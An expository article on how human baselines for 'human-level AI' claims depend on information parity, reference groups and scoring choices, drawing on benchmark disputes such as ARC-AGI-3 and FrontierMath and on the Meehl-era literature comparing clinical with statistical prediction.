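# Information parity in human baselines for claims of human-level AI

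## What a human baseline is and what makes one fair

A human baseline is the score, time or work product of people on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's. The people who attempt the task for this purpose are called baseliners. Nearly every claim that a system is "human-level" or "superhuman" rests on such a baseline, and the conditions under which the baseliners worked can change it substantially. The problem is older than modern AI. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl was already setting conditions for a fair contest between clinicians and formulas. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged current methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the comparisons people make with them.

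In an invented example, a company tests its model on 200 hospital prescriptions, half of which contain a dangerous combination of drugs. The model classifies 180 of them correctly, or 90%. Twelve hospital pharmacists classify the same 200 and average 156 correct, or 78%. The company announces that its model outperforms pharmacists. But the pharmacists saw only the text of each prescription during the test, without the drug interaction database, patient's record and telephone they have at work. The 12-point gap therefore doesn't show that the model would outperform pharmacists who have their usual resources.

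The result shows something, though less than the announcement claimed. Information parity means that both sides have the same case facts, tools and knowledge of outcomes when they answer. On paper this test meets that condition, since it gave both sides the same materials and neither had the database. But if the model's training text included the standard handbooks on interactions, the model had already learned much of what the database contains, which the pharmacists have never had a reason to memorise.

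### Conditions that can differ

Humans and models should at least answer the same items, but often they don't. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models had overtaken the human score. On most of its tasks, the models answered the full test set while people answered a small sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 items, about 3% of the test set. The margin of error for a sample that small is roughly six points either way, which is more than the 3.4 points by which one of the leading models beat the human score.

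With the items settled, these conditions can still differ:

- the case facts, such as a bare prescription or a prescription plus the patient's kidney function;
- the tools, which include databases, search engines, colleagues and, by now, AI assistants;
- knowledge of later events, since a model whose training data run past the date of a case may have read how it ended;
- the time allowed;
- the number of attempts, and whether anyone tells the participant that the last one was wrong;
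- effort and pay, meaning what a person stands to gain from a right answer and, for a model, how much work its developer puts into prompts and software around it;
- instructions and practice.

Either side can have the advantage. Declerck and colleagues found that the people behind the human scores they examined were paid from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and suspected that low pay had depressed some of the scores. People also tire and forget, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, so a long test session puts them at a disadvantage to a model. On the other hand, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question, with no worked examples.

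The number of attempts people are allowed can change a human baseline considerably. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) had 946 online workers try visual puzzles from the evaluation set of ARC, a reasoning benchmark that asks solvers to infer a rule from a few example grids. Average accuracy was 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. A model that scored 55% would be above the human average for one attempt but below the average for two or three.

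Disclosing how an AI test differs from the human one takes little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state any important differences. This lets readers discount a comparison, but it doesn't settle which differences a good test should remove. That depends on what the tester wants to claim.

### Three claims behind "human-level"

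"Human-level" can express at least three claims, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | For the pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ability | Matched: both sides work under the same conditions | Same text, same tools, same time |
| Equal best performance | Best-effort: each side gets whatever brings out its best | Database, records and ample time for the people; tuned prompts and search for the model |
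| Equal usefulness in practice | Working-conditions: each side works as it would on the job | A normal shift on a real ward, with the model installed as the hospital would install it |

The company's comparison was close to matched. It supports a narrow claim about ability: given only the text, the model spots dangerous combinations better than these pharmacists do. Suppose the company then gives the same prescriptions to twelve other pharmacists, along with the database and the patient records, and they average 190, or 95%. The model's 180 is now the lower score, and the claim about best performance fails unless the model also does better with a database.

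The claim about usefulness has even less support, because half the prescriptions in the company's test set were dangerous. On a ward, the share might be one in fifty. If the model's twenty errors were ten missed dangers and ten false alarms, then among 1,000 ward prescriptions it would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous ones but also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be real. We can't tell from the 200 test prescriptions whether that would be better than a pharmacist who can ring the doctor.

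Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw the same boundary in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools in tests of cognitive abilities, but they add that such tests are no substitute for trying a system in its intended workflow. They also recognize that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a test meant to measure memory for historical events measures searching instead if the system can search the web.

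Identical conditions can mislead even when ability is the only question. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from psychology between competence, what a creature knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare when shown an object floating in mid-air. This suggests that they expect it to fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

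Firestone applies this to image classifiers in two ways. Sometimes the tester should put both sides under the same limit. Classifiers of the 2010s gave certain patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. At other times the tester should adapt the test to a difference between them. In one experiment, people shown ever smaller patches of a photograph abruptly stopped recognising the object at some size, whereas the networks' performance declined gradually. The experimenters had chosen the patches to suit human vision. When Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit the networks, the networks failed abruptly as well, so much of the apparent difference had come from giving both sides the same patches.

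A human baseline can also include people working with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, had two people attempt each task under conditions close to the model's, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code running Opus 4.8, the same model they were compared with. The model did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks. The comparison is matched in that both sides had the model, so the gap measures what a person adds to Opus 4.8 rather than how well people do alone.

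A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to agree on what a test is comparing. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public play each game (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The human baseline for each level is the number of moves made by the middle player among those who finished. A model's score is the ratio of that number to the model's own number of moves, squared. If the person needed 10 moves and the model 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. The best models scored below 1% in the spring of 2026.

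The players had no preparation, so for its official scores the Foundation refused to give models a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. It argued that scores obtained with a hand-built harness measure the builder's ingenuity. It had some evidence for this, since one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0.0% in another. OpenAI replied in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the set-up retained its earlier reasoning and compacted long histories.

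By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with what EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) calls a Provider Adapter. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also with an adapter.

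OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument about memory. A person at the Foundation's testing centre remembers what she was thinking three moves ago, so a set-up that wipes a model's reasoning does not obviously match her conditions. The Foundation is right about harnesses tuned to the games. They make the comparison best-effort for the model alone, since nobody coached the people.

### Who stands for "human"

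A human baseline also depends on the reference group, the people whose performance stands for "human". They could be crowd workers, average professionals or the best specialists. The company's model would probably have looked better if it had been compared with medical students instead of pharmacists, and the gap might have disappeared if the company had tested specialists in drug interactions.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of that sample a system outscores. They concede that even a score at the 99th percentile of a practical sample would need further scrutiny, because no such sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the whole world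 population as the reference. If a share *p* of humanity could answer an item, its difficulty is −log *p* to some base. With base 10, an item is at level 2 if one person in a hundred would get it right, and at level 3 if one in a thousand would.

A baseline for the world population would put many benchmarks on a single scale. Nobody has tested the world population, so Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the people who did sit tests such as PISA, the international survey of school pupils. They check the extrapolations against subgroups with known results, which helps, but the baseline still depends partly on a model's estimates of human performance. For most decisions a narrower group seems more useful anyway; a hospital, for example, would want a comparison with hospital pharmacists.

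A human baseline can also be low because people disagree with the answer key. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks on humour, morals and social reasoning. The participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, judging whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 90% on that task would count as superhuman for matching the key where most people disagreed with it. The paper distinguishes matching human accuracy ("human-level") from making similar errors and being unsure in similar places ("human-like"), and a high score is no evidence of the second.

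### Average, best and pooled scores

Even when the group is fixed, one set of answers gives several human scores. Suppose five people answer ten yes/no questions, and a tick marks a right answer.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 7 |
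| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 6 |
| Dev | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 5 |
| Eva | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | 4 |

The average person scores 60%, and the best, Ana, scores 80%. A panel that decides by majority vote gets the first seven of the ten questions right and scores 70%. A model with seven right answers is therefore better than the average person, level with the panel and worse than Ana.

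Another way of pooling counts a question as solved if anyone on the panel solved it. That gives 90%, but a real panel could submit those answers only if it knew whom to believe on each question. Five people tossing coins would "solve" 97% of yes/no questions this way. The method makes more sense for problems where a solver can check the answer.

The best score can also mislead. If all five people had a 60% chance of getting each question right, the top scorer would still get eight or more right about six times in ten. Ana may be an expert or may have been lucky, and ten questions are too few to tell which.

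Scores in real baselines vary just as widely. In the ARC study by LeGris and colleagues, the average person solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles within three attempts, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each. Scores vary less among stronger solvers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the original benchmark's private test scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle.

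The choice of human baseline determined whether AI came out ahead when the research group Epoch AI tested people on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest in which eight teams of four or five strong mathematicians had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, above the teams' average of 19% but below the 35% of problems that at least one team solved.

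Epoch AI thought the average was probably too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. It thought the combined figure was probably too high, because humans got eight attempts at every problem and the model got one. It settled on an estimate of 20–30% for the human baseline on the contest. Adjusting for the harder mix of problems in the contest raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, where it had scored 19%, so Epoch AI did not put much trust in the adjustment. The contest is now out of date as a measure of AI, since by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem.

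Statements about what "humans" can do may also pool results from different people. The Foundation's report on ARC-AGI-3 states that humans can solve 100% of its games. A game qualified if at least two of its ten players finished it, so the statement would be true even if eight of the ten players failed each game. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, similarly included only puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that when 407 people worked through a larger pool of candidate puzzles, 62% of attempts succeeded.

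## The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

From the 1920s onward, researchers compared two ways of predicting what would become of a prisoner, student or patient. In clinical prediction, a person such as a doctor, parole officer or bank manager combines the facts of a case in their head. In mechanical prediction, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always lead to the same answer. The rules were often crude, but they usually did at least as well as the people. Much of the dispute was about whether the comparisons had been fair to the people.

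### Three early studies

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a study of parole. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, including his age, his crime and his sentence, and counted how many were favourable. The sociologist Karl Schuessler later reprinted Burgess's table for 1,000 men:

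| Favourable facts | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book that started the dispute, gives figures for two of the psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's tally. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally.

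The psychiatrists had access to all 21 facts. Unlike the tally, they could also class a man as "doubtful" and make no prediction. Nobody knows how many men they put in that category.

Burgess's table suggests how much the option to abstain could have helped the psychiatrists. If the rule predicts failure for men with six points or fewer and success for everyone else, its predictions of failure are right about 69% of the time and its predictions of success 77%, almost exactly the figures in Meehl's book. If the rule also makes no prediction for the 287 men with seven to nine points, close to half of whom failed, its predictions of success are right 86% of the time, slightly more often than either psychiatrist's. This cut-off was chosen with hindsight, but the result means that abstention alone could explain the psychiatrists' lead on successes.

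When Grove and Meehl reviewed the later literature, they left out comparisons in which only the clinicians could reserve judgement. They made an exception where a study's description showed that "maybe" expressed middling confidence. For those studies, they could score yes, maybe and no as 1, 2 and 3 and keep every case in the comparison.

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin's study, published in 1943, gave the people a different advantage. He wanted to predict the first-term grades of 162 freshmen who had entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers for each student, high school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation that came from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers and much more:

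- a preliminary interviewer's notes;
- a vocational interest test and a personality inventory;
- further aptitude and achievement tests;
- an eight-page form on which the student described such things as hobbies, siblings and whether there was a quiet place to study;
- their own interview with the student.

Among the men, predicted and actual grades correlated at .35 for the counsellors and .45 for the equation. Among the women, the correlations were .69 and .70, respectively. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the two methods. Grove and Meehl later called the men's difference significant and put it at 8% of predicted variance, which is .45² minus .35². With only 73 men, the gap could easily be chance, so Meehl's earlier reading seems safer. The counsellors' extra material gave them no visible advantage over a clerk applying the equation to two numbers.

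A 1941 study by Wittman has the most lopsided result and the least trustworthy outcome measure. The patients had schizophrenia and were about to receive electroshock therapy. Wittman's prognosis scale had 30 items, rated from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, but others required much interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on the importance previous studies had given them. The psychiatric staff made their own prognoses at a conference before treatment began.

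After treatment, a staff meeting sorted the 343 patients into five outcomes. The scale had correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of those in full remission, and the psychiatrists for 52%. For patients who had not improved, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all five outcomes, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right for 41%.

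Staff who had made a prognosis could have influenced the rating of how the patient turned out. Grove and Meehl think this probably happened to some extent and raised the psychiatrists' score, in which case the psychiatrists lost by 36 points even with that advantage. But the scale's 81% hit rate is remarkably high for a five-way psychiatric outcome, and it would be good to know whether anyone at the staff meeting had seen its predictions too.

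### Meehl's argument and his two conditions

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the mechanical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that the exception should have counted as a tie because its test statistics were inflated.

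Meehl drew only a cautious conclusion from these results. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis. He also conceded that little was known about the skill of the clinicians, one of whom was an "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician". He thought Sarbin's earlier, sweeping conclusion in favour of statistics was premature.

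He did insist on a distinction between collecting data and combining them. Wittman's scale used psychiatrists' impressions, so its success did not show that tests were better than interviews. It suggested only that adding up recorded impressions worked better than discussing them.

Many clinicians replied that they used both methods, so there was nothing to dispute. Meehl agreed that a researcher can get ideas from anywhere. But if the counsellor's forecast for a college applicant is favourable and the equation's is unfavourable, the college must still admit or reject her, so it needs to know which forecast to trust.

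Others objected that a formula describes groups, whereas a clinician deals with one unique person. Meehl and his allies replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would much rather have one bullet in the revolver than five, even though that single pull of the trigger is as unique as any patient. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, finds that no one has significantly improved since 1954 on his defence of applying group statistics to individuals.

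Meehl also set rules for comparing the two methods. The two most important, restated in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), are that the clinician and the formula should base their predictions on exactly the same data, and that the formula should gain nothing from chance patterns in the cases used to build it.

The second condition is easier to satisfy. An equation with ten weights fitted to forty students will partly fit chance patterns in those forty, so it will predict their outcomes more accurately than other students'. Researchers usually address this by testing the equation on new cases, as Sarbin did. They can also give every factor the same weight, so that there are no weights to overfit, or fit the equation to so many cases that chance patterns hardly matter.

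Burgess's tally gave equal weight to 21 factors. Grove and Meehl describe the favourable factors as the ones experts considered favourable. But Burgess's table has a column for factors "above the average", which suggests that factors were classed as favourable based on the parole records. If so, the tally was tested on the same men whose records were used to build it. Because the factors were unweighted and there were at least 1,000 men, this probably gave the tally only a small advantage.

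The first condition concerns the facts of the case at the moment of judgement. As Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained in *Science* in 1989, it doesn't require both sides to have learned from the same past cases. Sarbin's equation came from one earlier sample of students, while his counsellors had years of experience with students. No experimenter could equalise the two, because counsellors can't unlearn what their work has taught them. Equalising them would also be undesirable, because the ability to learn from past cases is part of what the study compares.

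In the invented pharmacist example, a model trained on the handbooks on drug interactions has a kind of past experience, which Meehl's first condition permits. But if the training text included the answers to the 200 test prescriptions, the comparison would violate the second condition, because the cases would no longer be fresh.

Researchers often broke the first condition, that both sides have the same facts, usually by giving the clinician more. Dawes and colleagues therefore explain what can be concluded from each arrangement. If both sides have the same facts, the result is a fair comparison. If the person has everything the formula has and more, a win for the formula is informative because it had fewer facts, but a win for the person is ambiguous because the formula might have won with the extra facts. They found no study in which the formula had the extra facts, though a win for the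 person in such a study would have been strong evidence for clinical judgment. If each side has facts the other lacks, as apparently happened in a 1988 study of chest pain, the result is hard to interpret.

The reasoning about extra facts assumes that they can't hurt, but Dawes and colleagues themselves mention that irrelevant information can distract a clinician. Sarbin's counsellors might have predicted better without the interview, so the study can't establish that the equation would have won on equal data. The study is still relevant to what a college should do, since its counsellors will interview the students anyway. Studies in which clinicians and formulas had the same facts are better evidence for the more general claim about combining data, and Dawes and colleagues report that the formulas won in all of them.

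### Holt's objections

The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1958, and again in 1970, that a contest could meet both conditions and still be unfair.

One complaint was that researchers had tuned the formulas to the outcome. They had fitted Sarbin's equation to the grades of earlier Minnesota students, so its weight for high school rank was already set for the outcome it would be used to predict. Nobody had taken the counsellors through the same records before they made their predictions. Testing the equation on new students doesn't answer the complaint, because those students attended the same university and earned the same kind of grades.

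Meehl could partly answer Holt's complaint from the studies. Of the fifteen that combined several variables, only seven used efficient statistical methods to set the weights. The other eight set them by judgement or another suboptimal method, as Wittman did, so their formulas lacked much of the advantage Holt objected to. The formulas still generally did at least as well as the clinicians.

How much Holt's point matters depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A parole board choosing between a psychiatrist and a statistical table can easily have the table tuned to the board's own records, so a comparison of how the two would perform in practice should include that tuning. But if the claim is that people are worse at combining facts, they should also get to study past outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg later tried this by giving interpreters of personality tests practice with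 feedback.

Holt also objected that experimenters had given clinicians unfamiliar tasks and little data. A psychologist trained to understand patients' personalities might have to predict a student's grade average, sometimes from a sheet of test scores and without meeting the student.

The complaint about thin data doesn't apply to Sarbin's study, or to a similar one by Melton. Melton's fourteen counsellors each interviewed students for 45 minutes to an hour and predicted their grades immediately afterwards. They also had more test results than the two-variable equation used. The equation's average error across 543 freshmen was significantly smaller than theirs. The counsellors were graduate students, though, so a critic like Holt could object that Melton had tested beginners.

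Later researchers tested people on predictions they made for a living rather than on unfamiliar tasks. In a 1976 study by Libby, bank loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method.

In a larger test, interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board saw each prisoner, had the earlier staff reports and rated the risk of future crime. Carroll and colleagues compared those ratings with what happened in the year after release, when about a quarter of the parolees failed in some way. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was .06. A model using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22, which is still weak. Among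 parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' rating of assaultive potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with .45 for whether the person had ever used heroin.

These interviewers were doing their normal job with their normal information, so Holt's objection doesn't apply to them. However, the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions, and it released about 85% of the prisoners. Most of the prisoners whom interviewers considered too dangerous to release therefore stayed in prison, where nobody could find out whether the interviewers had been right. This hides any skill the interviewers had in spotting the worst risks, and probably affects their score more than the model's.

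Some defenders of clinical judgement wanted the best clinician to represent the profession. Meehl doubted that this would change the overall result much. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, three members of the freshman dean's office and a formula predicted the grades of 100 students. Only one of the three beat the formula, and the margin was not significant. Three of Melton's fourteen counsellors also beat the equation, again by insignificant margins. Meehl suspected that such a winner might be only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" among people who all guessed about equally badly. A researcher would have to follow a group of clinicians over time to see whether the same ones kept winning, but only five of the studies in his review had scored the clinicians separately.

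### Gathering facts and combining them

Holt's most lasting objection was that the studies neglected much of a clinician's skill. Before anyone can combine the facts, someone has to decide which facts matter and get them from a frightened patient or a guarded prisoner, which a formula can't do. A comparison that starts after the facts are on paper leaves out the part of the job that people may be best at.

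In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reorganised the evidence so that this skill would get its due. He classified each method twice, by how the facts were collected and by how they were combined. The studies already described fill most of the resulting grid:

| Source of the facts | A person combines them | A formula combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | An interviewer sums up her own impressions | Wittman's scale adds up ratings from a psychiatric examination |
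| Tests and records | A psychologist interprets a sheet of test scores | Sarbin's equation weighs school rank and aptitude score |
| Both | Sarbin's counsellors weigh the scores, the form and the interview | An equation includes test scores and interview ratings |

Comparing Sarbin's counsellors with his equation means moving diagonally across this grid, because both the source of the facts and the method of combining them change. Sawyer's classification made it possible to compare across a row, where only the method changes. Mechanical combination did as well as clinical combination or better, whatever the source of the facts, but human judgement was often useful as a source. Sawyer advised clinicians to record their observations as ratings and let a formula combine them.

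Two studies illustrate this well because the same people supplied the ratings and made the predictions. Meehl's book describes one in which skilled readers of social work cases read the record of a client's first interview and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula combining those ratings correlated .62 with later ratings of the client's progress, and .52 in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no validity and didn't agree with one another.

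The other study, published by Einhorn in 1972, concerned Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Pathologists rated nine features they considered relevant on biopsy slides, then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula based on the nine ratings had a modest but significant one. The pathologists had evidently seen useful information on the slides but had not used it well in their overall ratings.

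So Holt was right that the early contests undervalued clinicians, and Sawyer addressed his complaint with a grid that divides the work between clinician and formula. But the division isn't perfectly clean. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a general impression, such as a psychiatrist's report that a patient "seems to be falling apart", is a fact for the formula to use or already a clinical combination of smaller facts. They have no firm rule for telling which, because nearly every input to a formula depends on someone's judgement.

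### The broken leg

Even a good formula will sometimes omit a decisive fact. Meehl gave the example of a professor who might go to the cinema on a particular night. An equation based on his age, academic field and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the equation, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

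Meehl accepted that people should override the formula in such a case. But people often mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes/no predictions right, and two of its errors are true broken-leg cases. Someone who overrides it only in those two cases gets 82 right. If she also overrides it in 20 ordinary cases that seem special to her, and the formula was right in 16 of them, she loses 16 and gains 4. She ends up with 70, fewer than the formula's 80. For yes/no predictions, overriding improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

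In the few experiments that gave people a formula's prediction and let them adjust it, their changes generally made it less accurate. Melton's counsellors tended to be less accurate than the equation even when they knew its prediction, though the difference was borderline significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the better ones.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (as Dawes and colleagues recount) got a similar result with baseball. They asked people to identify past winners of an annual most valuable player award, and told them that the candidate whose team had finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less.

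Robyn Dawes looked for real broken-leg cases, in which people have good reason to overrule a formula, while helping to select graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He had found that a formula could screen out many of the applicants the admissions committee went on to reject, without losing any it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he also included every applicant who had failed it and seemed to have some particular strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This shows that the committee would hardly ever have made exceptions to the formula, but not whether the exceptions would have done well, since none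 of these applicants got in.

The additional facts do sometimes seem to help. In a study of business forecasting, Blattberg and Hoch concluded that a prediction should give equal weight to the model and the manager, because the managers had inside information that the models lacked. In 1989, Brannen and colleagues found that a critical care doctor made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for seriously ill patients. The doctor had taken the patient's history and examined the patient, and could have noticed things the score left out. Under Meehl's first condition, that result is weak evidence of whether the doctor or the score was better at combining facts. By 1991 the system had a new version, APACHE-III, which outdid doctors' judgements in predicting whether intensive care patients would leave hospital alive.

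## What unequal information did to the results

The doctor who made better predictions than APACHE-II had examined the patient. In most comparisons of this kind, the clinicians also had more information than the formula used. By the 1990s there were enough studies to sort them by what information each side had, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) did so to see whether the extra information had helped.

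### A count of 136 studies

Grove's team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared a human prediction about health or behaviour with a mechanical one. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. Grove and Meehl published early results in 1996. The predictions included diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies. Some of the people making them had no relevant experience, and others were medical subspecialists.

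The team included a study only if the clinicians and the formula had the same facts, or if one side had all of the other's facts and more. For example, a study qualified if the clinician had four facts and the formula used two of them. The team excluded studies in which each side had a fact the other lacked. The rule allowed studies in which the formula had more facts, but there weren't any. In a majority of the 136 included studies, the clinicians had more.

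Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so the team converted both to a common scale. A hit rate *p* becomes arcsin √*p*, and a correlation *r* becomes ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The effect size is the formula's converted score minus the clinicians', so a positive number means the formula did better. Where a study made several comparisons, the team took the median difference.

They treated a difference of 0.1 in either direction as a decisive win, a threshold that Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. It corresponds to a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of .57 against .50. When the predictors are more accurate, 0.1 corresponds to a smaller gap in percentage points, such as 87% against 80% or 95% against 90%. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the threshold as about five points, which is right only when the clinicians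 have a hit rate of about 90%.

By this standard 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinicians. (The early count in 1996 was 64, 64 and 8.) Formulas rarely lost, but they won in fewer than half of the studies. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they fared against the formula.

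A later review covered hiring and university admissions. In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The average correlations between predictions and outcomes were:

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
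| Grade average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

Here too, the experts had every fact the formula had, and often more. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula no longer outperformed the experts on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the formula on either of those two.

### What the extra facts were worth

The formula's lead over the clinicians was almost the same when the clinicians had more data (0.10) as when both sides had equal data (0.11). If the clinicians were right half the time, those leads would mean the formula was right about 60% and 61% of the time. If the extra data had helped the clinicians, the formula's lead should have been noticeably smaller in the studies where they had more.

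The eight studies that clinicians won are only weak evidence that extra data helped them. Clinicians had more data than the formula in seven of the eight, and Grove and Meehl suggest that these wins came from a combination of chance and extra information. But clinicians also had more data in most of the studies they didn't win. If they had more data in 60% of all the studies, a random set of eight would include at least seven such studies about one time in ten.

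More surprisingly, clinicians apparently did worse relative to the formula in studies where they had an interview to draw on. The formula's lead was 0.224 in those studies and 0.070 in studies where they had none. If clinicians were right half the time, the formula would be right 72% of the time with the larger lead and 57% with the smaller one.

The two figures come from different studies, so they don't prove that the interviews made people's predictions worse. Researchers may have used interviews mostly for outcomes that people predict badly anyway, such as how a psychiatric patient will fare. Extra data in general made no difference, which is odd if interviews matter so much. Perhaps other kinds of extra data helped enough to offset the harm from interviews.

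Reviewers can also wrongly record what information each side had. Kuncel and colleagues list the interview, the personality test and the vocational interest test among the predictors in Sarbin's equation for student grades, but the equation used only high school rank and an aptitude score. That error makes a study in which the counsellors knew far more look like one with equal information. A few such errors could hide a real difference between the two groups of studies.

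Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. Recht reports that 52% of its 48 results favoured statistical methods, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinical judgment, an overall split similar to Grove's. But the review did find that the gap in accuracy varied with the amount of information available to the clinicians and the formulas.

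The two reviews can both be right, because the total amount of information is a different variable from how much more information the clinicians had than the formula. Suppose a formula is right 60% of the time with five facts and 70% with twenty, while a clinician is right 55% of the time with either. The formula's lead grows from 5 percentage points to 15. But the clinician and the formula have the same facts in each comparison, so both comparisons would go into Grove's "equal data" group, which would not show the increase.

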